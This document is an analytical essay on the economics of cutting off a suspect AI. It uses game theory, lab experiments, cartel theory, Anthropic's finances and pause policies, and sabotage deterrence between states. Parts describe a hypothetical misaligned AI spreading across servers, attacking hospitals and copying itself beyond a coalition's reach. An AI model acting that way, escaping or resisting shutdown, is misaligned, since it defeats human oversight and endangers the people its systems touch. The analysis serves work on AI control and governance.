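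Students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn about $6 to $35 in two hours. A cloud firm deciding whether to drop a major customer has far more at stake, and it decides through executives and lawyers. The experiments show that groups can fail even when every member would gain from success, and that size, shared history and visible signals affect the result. They don't measure how likely Google or a utility is to refuse, so the laboratory percentages are not valid inputs for the layer formula.

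Some evidence suggests that real suppliers would coordinate better than students. In *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?*, Cooper (2006) compared undergraduates with executives who had at least ten years' work experience. Both played managers trying to rescue a failing group, and the executives succeeded significantly faster. They offered much the same financial incentives as the undergraduates but were more likely to send the kind of message that worked.

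Other evidence suggests that coordination is harder than it looks in the laboratory. Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when their members can communicate. In *Ten Isn't Large!*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023) used a game about bank runs and found that the behavior of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups. When the better outcome was risky enough, the larger groups always settled on the worse one. This problem with large groups matters more for electricity, which thousands of utilities supply, than for memory chips.

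The players in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could also see that they would gain from success, because the payoff table gave everyone more money if all chose 7 than if all chose 1. A supplier that considers the AI harmless, like firm C in the first section's example, has no guarantee that it would gain from a successful cut-off.

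## When refusing is in each party's own interest

Even a supplier convinced of the danger may do better by serving the AI, because its own refusal may change nothing. Suppose a party gains b from a successful cut-off and loses k, including lost revenue, by refusing. If everybody keeps serving, each party's payoff is 0.

### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms, A and B, host the AI, and the cut-off works only if both refuse. For b = 100 and k = 20, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

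| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 80, 80 | −20, 0 |
| A serves | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

A gets 0 by serving, whatever B does. By refusing, A gets 80 if B also refuses and loses 20 if B serves. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, and to defect if it does not. It is an equilibrium for both firms to refuse or for both to serve. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, though each could catch a hare alone.

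The payoffs change if each refusal does some good by itself. Suppose each firm's refusal shuts down some of the copies, which is worth 15 to each of the two firms. Refusing still costs 20.

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| A serves | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by serving, whatever B does. It gets 15 instead of 10 if B refuses, and 0 instead of −5 if B serves. B is in the same position, so both serve and get 0, although each would get 10 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With n firms, where each refusal is worth g to every firm, it arises whenever g is less than k but n × g is more than k.

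Trust is enough for cooperation in an assurance game, because A wants to refuse if it is sure that B will refuse too. In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by serving the AI even if it is sure that B will refuse, so cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for serving.

### When a single refusal matters

If a refusal does no good by itself, it benefits the party that makes it only when it is pivotal, meaning that it decides whether the cut-off succeeds. If a pivotal refusal is worth b to a party, and the party loses k by refusing, it should refuse when the chance that its refusal is pivotal exceeds k/b.

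When a coalition tries to close a whole supply layer, the cut-off works only if every party refuses, so a party is pivotal when all the others refuse. It should refuse if it thinks the chance that all the others will refuse is above k/b. If b is greater than k, this is an assurance game. If b is smaller than k, the party should serve whatever the others do, like firm C in the first section when it valued a cut-off at only 1.

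A party does better by free-riding if the cut-off would succeed without it. Suppose a cut-off needs nine of ten firms. One firm's choice then decides the outcome only if exactly eight of the other nine refuse. If each of them independently refuses with probability 0.9, the chance of that is 39%, and a firm with b = 100 and k = 20 should refuse. If each refuses with probability 0.99, the chance falls to 8%, and the firm should serve the AI. So when a cut-off can succeed with one firm missing, the firms most confident that the others will refuse have a reason not to.

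### How confident ten suppliers must be

Suppose a cut-off needs all ten suppliers, and each has b = 100 and k = 20. A supplier should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other nine will all refuse. If each of the nine refuses independently with probability p, the chance that all nine do is p⁹, which exceeds 0.2 only when p is above about 0.84.

Now suppose the suppliers think the AI is only 30% likely to be dangerous, and that cutting off a harmless AI benefits nobody. The expected benefit falls to 30, while the cost stays at 20 because a supplier loses its customer either way. The chance that all nine others refuse must exceed 20/30, so p must be above about 0.96. The table gives the required p for other numbers of suppliers.

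| Suppliers, all needed | AI certainly dangerous | 50% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 45% | 63% | 82% |
| 10 | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| 50 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Doubt about the threat therefore damages cooperation in the same way as greed. A supplier that would lose 20 by refusing and is 30% sure of the danger behaves like one that is certain but would lose 67. If the suppliers thought the AI less than 20% likely to be dangerous, each would do better by serving it, even if it fully trusted the others to refuse.

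The required confidence is also a tipping point. If all ten certain suppliers think each of the others is 90% likely to refuse, all ten refuse. If they think it is 80%, all ten serve the AI, which seems to confirm their pessimism.

A supplier that knows nothing about the others' plans might well start below the tipping point. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes risk dominance, a rule John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for choosing between two equilibria. The rule assumes that a party's confidence that all the others will refuse is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A supplier in the example refuses if its confidence is above 20%, so under this assumption it has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that the other nine all refuse is 0.8⁹, or 13%, below the 20% each supplier needs. By this rule, the ten suppliers should expect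 one another to keep serving the AI. With only two suppliers, the rule favors refusing as long as the cost is less than half the benefit.

Van Damme and Carlsson also doubt that people will choose an outcome just because it is better for everyone. They describe a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate to take it even if they could talk to the other person first.

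### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people will pay to avoid a loss that would hit everyone in their group. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended up below €120, or €20 per student, the group's members risked losing everything they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

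When a group that missed the target had a 50% risk of losing its remaining money, a student who kept all €40 could expect to end up with €20 if the group failed, the same as after paying a fair share and succeeding. So the groups had nothing to gain on average from meeting the target. At a 90% risk, a student who kept everything in a failing group could expect only €4. Half the groups still failed, even though everyone knew the target and the odds.

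In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg separated two kinds of doubt. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

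When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Most students in these groups also bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% kept their pledges when they knew the number.

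These results are consistent with Milinski and colleagues' because Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15, whereas lowering the risk in Milinski's experiment also lowered the expected loss. Doubt about whether an AI is dangerous at all is more like Milinski's case. A supplier that is sure the harm would be serious but unsure how serious may still cooperate.

The follow-up *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested when cooperation breaks down. It had 500 students play the same game with five ranges for the required number of chips. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. With a range 10 chips wide, one more chip could cut the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which was worth €1.50. With a range 20 chips wide, it was worth only €0.75. In theory, players should therefore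 cooperate when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and face a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

| Chips needed | Groups (of 10) certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 |
| 145–155 | 4 |
| 140–160 | 0 |
| 135–165 | 0 |
| 100–200 | 0 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140–160 treatment suffered it. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so they may not be independent evidence. But the sharp drop between the second and third rows is new.

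The same calculation applies to suppliers that don't know how little computing power an AI can run on. Suppose there are fifty firms, and the number that must refuse is equally likely to be anything from 31 to 50. One more refusal then raises the chance of success by at most 5 percentage points. With b = 100, that increase is worth 5 to each firm, while refusing costs it 20. Each firm therefore does better by serving the AI, whatever the others do, although each would gain 80 if all fifty refused. If the firms knew that the number was between 47 and 50, the fiftieth refusal would add 25 points, and it would again be an equilibrium for all fifty to refuse. Better estimates of what the AI needs could therefore make firms more willing to refuse.

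More recent evidence suggests that uncertainty does less harm when people can watch one another over several rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a ten-round game like Milinski's with 240 participants. Groups that knew they had to collect $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, while groups told only that the target lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a narrower range. A range of $84–156 made no difference, but groups given $108–132 contributed more in the remaining rounds and had a 61% chance, though with only ten groups per treatment that rise was not statistically significant.

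All these players at least knew the range of possible requirements and the odds of each. The abstract of *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they did not know the odds. Suppliers facing a suspect AI probably wouldn't know the odds either, since nobody could tell them.

### When each party has slightly different evidence

Suppliers will also have their own logs and experts, so each will reach a slightly different estimate of the danger. Game theorists model this with global games, in which each party gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the true payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that even tiny differences between the readings can leave only one equilibrium where there had been two. When there are two parties with two choices each, the remaining equilibrium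 is the risk-dominant one.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an example of two investors that also fits two suppliers. Let θ measure how strongly the true situation favors refusing. A supplier that refuses gains θ if the other also refuses, and θ − 1 if the other serves. A supplier that serves gets 0 either way. If both knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, both refusing and both serving would each be an equilibrium.

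Now suppose each supplier sees only its own reading of θ, with a small random error. A supplier whose reading is below 0 serves. A supplier whose reading is exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other's reading is lower and so the other will serve. Its expected payoff from refusing is at most −½, so it serves too. A supplier with a slightly higher reading can work this out, so it also serves, and the argument continues up to a reading of ½. The same reasoning works downward from 1, where a supplier would refuse whatever the other did. So both serve below ½ and refuse above it. Between 0 and ½, they serve even though both would gain by refusing together.

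This reasoning is discouraging when ten suppliers must all refuse for the cut-off to work. Suppose they all refuse above the same level of alarm, and one supplier's reading is exactly at that level. It has no idea how its reading ranks among the ten, so there is a one in ten chance that its reading is the lowest and all nine others refuse. With b = 100, refusing is then worth 10 on average and costs 20. The suppliers will therefore start to refuse only at a level of alarm where b is at least 200. Below that level they keep serving the AI, even when b is 100 and a successful cut-off would leave each of them 80 better off.

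The argument assumes that sufficiently alarming evidence would make a supplier refuse to serve the AI even if it expected the others to serve it. That may not hold when a lone refusal achieves nothing, though a firm might refuse alone for fear of legal liability. If no evidence would make any supplier refuse alone, everybody serving the AI would remain an equilibrium.

Publishing the evidence could help. Morris and Shin point out that a public announcement has more effect than the same news received privately, because each party also learns what the others have heard. Private assurances are less reliable. One supplier can honestly share its evidence with another if it gains from the other's refusal only if it refuses too. But if it would gain by continuing to serve while the other refuses, for instance by taking over the customer, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The other supplier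 knows this and may ignore the warning.

Public information also weakens the prediction of a single outcome. *Common belief foundations of global games* notes that market prices can reveal what many parties privately believe, and that several equilibria may then be possible again. For example, suppliers might infer from a sharp fall in the AI developer's share price that others were alarmed too. If ten suppliers would otherwise all serve the AI, this would be an improvement, because they might instead all refuse.

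### Whether a mortal threat is enough

A threat to everybody's life might seem to make cooperation easy. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that if avoiding a known threshold for dangerous climate change is worth enough to every country, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because no country wants its defection to cause the catastrophe.

Large stakes do make a difference in the example with ten suppliers. If b rises from 100 to 10,000 and k stays at 20, each supplier needs to think each of the others is only 50% likely to refuse, down from 84%. Large stakes can also make up for doubt, because a 1% chance of losing 10,000 counts as much as a certain loss of 100. They would also solve the problem of the fifty firms that don't know how many must refuse, since a refusal that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success would be worth 500.

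But suppliers may not agree that the threat is mortal while they would still lose little by refusing. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger in their June 2026 dispute. A supplier that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million gets almost nothing from the larger b. Barrett himself told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero. Barrett and Dannenberg add in their 2014 paper that early warnings can be false and tend to arrive late, when few responses remain.

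Waiting for better evidence helps only if the cost of refusing doesn't rise faster than confidence in the danger. Suppose ten suppliers would each gain b = 100 from stopping a dangerous AI. At first they think the AI is 10% likely to be dangerous, and suspending a few accounts would cost each of them 5. That is half the expected benefit, so each needs to be about 93% confident that each of the others will refuse too. Later they are 90% sure, but the AI has spread through their customers' systems and refusing would cost each of them 60. That is two-thirds of the expected benefit, so the required confidence rises to 96%. Acting early is slightly easier in this case, but if the early suspension had cost each supplier 10, none of them would have gained by it.

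The objection is therefore most persuasive against expensive early measures, such as dropping a major customer for good. A short, reversible suspension may be cheap enough to justify on weak evidence.

Suppliers could also make refusing more attractive without resolving their doubts. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recommend the approach of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. Such a penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game if a defector loses more from the penalty than it gains by free-riding. For the ten suppliers with b = 100 and k = 20, a penalty of 10 for serving would lower the required confidence from 84% to 77%. A penalty above 20 would make refusing worthwhile whatever the others did, if somebody was willing to impose it.

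## What rival companies and rival states gain by continuing to serve

The examples so far put the cost of refusing at 20 and the benefit of a successful cut-off at 100. Actual costs depend mostly on how big a customer the suppliers would lose. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, so outsiders can now estimate what its suppliers would give up if one of its Claude models became the suspect AI.

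### The cost of refusing for a week

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The Amazon deal dates from April 2026, so its minimum averages about $200 million a week. Amazon would risk losing roughly that much if it refused service for a week, since it probably could not expect payment for computing power it withheld.

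All three cloud firms also sell access to Claude and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to cloud firms and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. A cloud firm that refused to serve Claude would lose Anthropic as a customer and Claude as a product, and its own customers could buy Claude from the other two.

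A cloud firm gains far less from serving a small customer. A thousand copies of the illustrative model run on 3,000 chips, which at $3 an hour per chip bring in about $1.5 million a week, a tiny fraction of Amazon's revenue.

| Who halts what for a week | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| A cloud firm stops 3,000 rented chips | $1.5 million |
| Amazon stops serving Anthropic | $200 million, plus resale fees |
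| Anthropic withdraws all its models | $1.3 billion in revenue |

The last row uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a figure from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus.

By the rule in the previous section, a supplier should refuse if the chance that its refusal decides whether the cut-off succeeds is greater than the cost divided by the benefit. If Amazon thought that chance was 50%, it would need to value a successful cut-off at more than $400 million to justify suspending Anthropic for a week. That is plausible for a cloud firm whose other customers the AI might attack. To justify giving up the whole contract, Amazon would need to value the cut-off at more than $220 billion.

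A firm that refuses service because of a false alarm may also have to pay damages. Standard cloud terms usually let a provider suspend an account that endangers its systems or its other customers, but they may not protect a provider that acted on a competitor's logs or on a prediction of what the AI might do next. If a cloud firm wrongly interrupted a tenth of Anthropic's sales for a week, Anthropic would lose about $130 million in revenue. The cloud firm might owe much less than that, because commercial contracts often limit claims for lost profits. Its lawyers would still have a reason to ask for more evidence, which takes time to gather.

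### When a supplier owns part of the developer

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) cites reports from before the listing that valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At that valuation, Amazon's stake would be worth $135 billion to $180 billion. Every 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $1.35 billion to $1.8 billion, or seven to nine times what it would lose on the contract in a week.

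Amazon loses contract revenue only if it refuses service itself, but its stake in the AI's developer loses value if the cut-off succeeds, no matter who refused. An ordinary free-rider hopes the others will refuse, whereas a part-owner that considers the danger slight may hope that nobody does. Such a part-owner also has a reason to dispute the evidence against the AI.

The same stake would make Amazon more eager for a cut-off if it were convinced of the danger, because a disaster caused by Claude would probably hurt Anthropic's value more than a short suspension would. Ownership therefore gives a supplier more reason to act on what it already believes, and a supplier that profits from an AI may be slow to accept that the AI is dangerous.

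Owning shares gives these suppliers little say over what Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A single share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon's power to stop Claude therefore comes from the servers it supplies.

The cloud firms also compete with Anthropic by selling their own AI models. If Google warned that Claude was dangerous and had to be shut off, Anthropic could reply that Google was trying to take its customers. Anthropic's ties to the cloud firms have already attracted antitrust scrutiny, and a joint refusal by its competitors to serve it would probably attract more.

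### Customers who can leave

Halting an AI is expensive because the developer must keep paying its bills while its customers may leave. Anthropic, for example, has fixed commitments to its suppliers, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*), so losing one of them would reduce its revenue by about 5% on average.

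If a week-long halt permanently drove away 5% of Anthropic's business, the company would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue over the following year at its third-quarter rate, more than twice what it would lose during the week itself. A rival that kept serving could pick up most of those customers, so it would gain from Anthropic's caution even if it meant Anthropic no harm.

Customers may be more patient than this suggests. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the quarter after the June 2026 order that made it withdraw two of its models. But its other models remained available, and demand was growing so fast that it could have hidden a sizable loss of business.

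### Promises to slow down if others do

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition affects a company's willingness to stop. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached a dangerous level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

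The company's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused alone, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams, under either of two conditions:

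- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

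Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to.

Each company can reasonably promise to cooperate once all the others do, but these promises may achieve nothing. Suppose three cloud firms each promised to stop serving a suspect AI if they saw strong evidence that the other two would stop. All three could keep their promises and still serve the AI forever, because each would be waiting for the others. They would need a way to commit at the same time, or one firm willing to go first.

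An unconditional promise may discourage a company from acknowledging danger. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. A cloud firm that had to refuse service once the evidence passed a certain point might likewise avoid looking for evidence. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest conditional promise to one the company would not keep. They worry, though, that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

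Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. So the company would accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to accept it too.

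### Delays that companies chose for themselves

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without waiting for its competitors. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models as well. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Five weeks earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

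Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but at most a quarter of the lead over China. The pressure to keep going during a short delay therefore comes mainly from other American companies, which one government could restrain together. A year-long delay could use up the whole lead over China.

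Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which would be a gain of over $100 billion at the valuations reported before the listing. This is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because Nolan also reports a rumor that weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. Some investors might have bought the shares because they believed it.

Reputation may also have played a part. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that good practices spread through reputation. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become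 more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that recruits may praise a practice just to show that they fit in, and that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI.

Cloud firms also have reputations to protect, and they compete for the same engineers. A firm that knowingly kept hosting an AI after it had attacked hospitals could lose customers who had nothing to do with AI and face lawsuits from the victims. These risks offset part of what a firm would lose by refusing to serve the AI, and they grow as the evidence becomes public.

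But postponing a future model is easier than stopping one that already earns money. Existing Claude models kept running during Anthropic's delay, and Anthropic's suppliers kept collecting their minimum payments. A cut-off would have to stop a model already in use, and suppliers that had not chosen to build it would bear some of the cost.

### What a state gains by keeping its own AI

A state has more to gain by defecting than a cloud firm does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country with sole possession of a vastly superhuman AI might gain decisive military superiority, for example through a cyberweapon that could destroy another country's critical infrastructure. If they are right, the reward for defecting grows as more countries give up their AIs, because the last country to keep one would have sole possession.

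This gives each state a reason to support cutting off its rival's AI and to protect its own. Amodei, who speaks for a company and not for the US government, similarly combines cooperation with competition. He welcomes the White House's steps toward an incident hotline with China and wants the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. But he also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China, and he rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Washington asked Beijing to shut down a Chinese AI, Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the request was meant to improve safety or to hold China back.

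A rival's motives can greatly weaken its warning. Suppose state Y thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI on its territory is dangerous. State X would warn Y with 90% probability if the AI were dangerous, but also with 60% probability if it were harmless, because X would gain from Y's loss. After a warning from X, Y should raise its estimate only to 14%. If the warning came from a neutral observer who was just as likely to warn of a real danger but would raise a false alarm about a harmless AI only 5% of the time, Y should raise its estimate to 67%.

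X could make its warning more credible by first shutting down its own copies of the AI, because it would be giving something up. But as Barnett points out, once others know a model exists, a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, even if it has. X could power off its chips and let Y's inspectors confirm it, but X would then lose everything else those chips were doing, and it could still keep a copy of the weights on a disk.

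Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. So a public plan for joint refusals could lead some states to prepare to defect.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose to restrain states by threats instead of agreement. They expect voluntary pauses by companies to do little against competition between states. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on nuclear deterrence. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project by secretly interfering with training, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. If every state expects this, none should try. They believe this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

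Sabotage does not require the target's consent, so it could in principle stop an AI that its own government protects. The states also do not have to agree on whether the AI is misaligned, because rivals have a reason to act either way. If its makers lose control of it, every state is in danger, and if they keep control, their rivals are in danger. But since rivals have a reason to act in both cases, a threat of sabotage reveals little about whether the AI is out of control, so it cannot resolve the dispute over evidence.

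The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Let G be what the state gains if its project succeeds, L what it loses if a rival wrecks the project, and q the chance of that. If abandoning the project is worth 0, the state should continue whenever (1 − q)G is greater than qL, so the threat works only if q is above G/(G + L). With G = 100 and L = 50, q must be above two-thirds. If a rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project and a 90% chance of then wrecking it, q is 81% and the state gives up. If the chance of noticing falls to 70%, q is 63% and the state continues.

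Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise this objection to sabotage as a strategy. They think the situation is stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, which moves it away from that balance.

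Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states rely on sabotage and low under the internationally agreed halt they favor, though they acknowledge that the halt would be harder to arrange. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states announce in advance how they would respond, make their data centers more transparent and build them far from cities.

Even a stable threat of sabotage would do little against a suspect AI that had already spread. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on large projects at sites a rival can find. To stop an AI that had spread, a rival would have to find and disable every site running a copy, and attacking so many sites could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

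## What cartel theory says about holding the refusal together

A joint refusal, like a cartel, depends on suppliers keeping a promise that each could profit by breaking. Cartel members agree to sell less than they could, which raises the price, and each could then earn more by secretly selling extra. Most cartels are illegal, so no court will enforce the agreement. Many collapse within a year, but some last for decades.

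### Cheating once and paying for it later

Cartel members deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat later. Suppose n firms make the same product at the same cost, and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all charge the agreed price, they share a profit of π in each period. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost the whole π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

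Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one dollar earned a period from now. A firm that keeps its promise earns

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and a firm that cheats earns π. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. A larger cartel is harder to sustain because each member gets a smaller share of the profit and could take more from the others by cheating.

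Even 0.90 is fairly easy to meet if firms can respond quickly, since it corresponds to an interest rate of 11% per period. A more serious problem is that there may be no next period. For a perfectly patient firm, δ is the probability that there will be a next period. The condition then means that the firms must expect at least as many periods, counting the present one, as there are firms. If everyone knows which period is the last, the agreement fails altogether. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so everybody cheats then. That leaves no punishment for cheating in the period before, and so on back to the first.

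Customers can make cheating on a cartel more tempting by placing fewer, larger orders. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between their makers. Whoever pays a suspect AI's bills could similarly offer one long contract to the first cloud firm that agrees to host it.

### Breakdowns without any cheating

The punishment works only if the other firms notice the cheating. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts make cartels unstable. According to Clarke (1983), Stigler also saw that what looks like cheating may be chance, because a firm that loses sales cannot be sure a rival took them. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed that a cartel could still police itself in such a market, though at a cost.

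Ivaldi and colleagues present a simple version with two firms, each of which sees only its own sales. In some periods, demand disappears by chance. Whenever a firm sells nothing, both firms cut their prices to cost for a fixed number of periods and then return to the high price. This deters cheating, because undercutting the other firm always starts a price war. Since nobody cheats, every price war that occurs results from a chance loss of demand. The firms must still fight it, or cheating would become profitable.

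If δ is 0.9 and bad luck occurs in 10% of periods, a two-period price war is long enough to deter cheating, and the firms spend about a sixth of their time in price wars. If bad luck occurs in 40% of periods, each war must last eight periods, and the firms spend about three-quarters of their time in price wars. Above 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

Ten cloud firms that had refused to serve a suspect AI could face the same uncertainty. If the AI kept sending messages, one of the ten might be serving it, or it might be running on hardware that none of them controlled. They could threaten to resume service whenever messages appeared, but then a false alarm would end the cut-off. A cartel can recover from a price war, but an AI that regains its servers for a day might copy itself to places the coalition cannot reach. The coalition therefore needs to find out who is serving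 the AI, while a price cartel can sometimes hold together without identifying who cheated.

### Why it pays to stay outside

Some suppliers may never join the refusal, because a firm outside a cartel benefits from the high price without having to limit its own sales. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed in 1983 that a cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists have since applied this test to environmental treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

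Suppose ten firms host copies of an AI. Each firm that refuses to serve it loses 20, but its refusal stops some copies, which is worth 15 to every firm, including itself. Two firms that refuse together each gain 30 and lose 20, for a net gain of 10. If either left, the other would stop refusing too and both would lose that gain, so both stay. A third firm would lose 20 to gain another 15, so it keeps serving the AI. The stable coalition therefore has just two members, and the eight firms outside it get 30 each. If all ten refused, each would net 130.

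If each refusal were worth only 3 to every firm, firms would gain from refusing only in a group of at least seven, and the stable coalition would have seven members. But those members would gain just 1 each, and even a refusal by all ten would bring each firm only 10. In this example, the larger coalition forms where there is less to gain from it. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) similarly finds that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends heavily on the problem, and may be fewer than three in one case and at least 200 in another.

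Dividing the parties into two coalitions, such as an American and a Chinese one, may not help. A VoxEU column reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements if there are many parties. Asking less of each member might work better. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a coalition can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partially. Cloud firms could, for example, begin by refusing the AI new servers while leaving its existing ones running, which would attract more members but wouldn't stop the AI.

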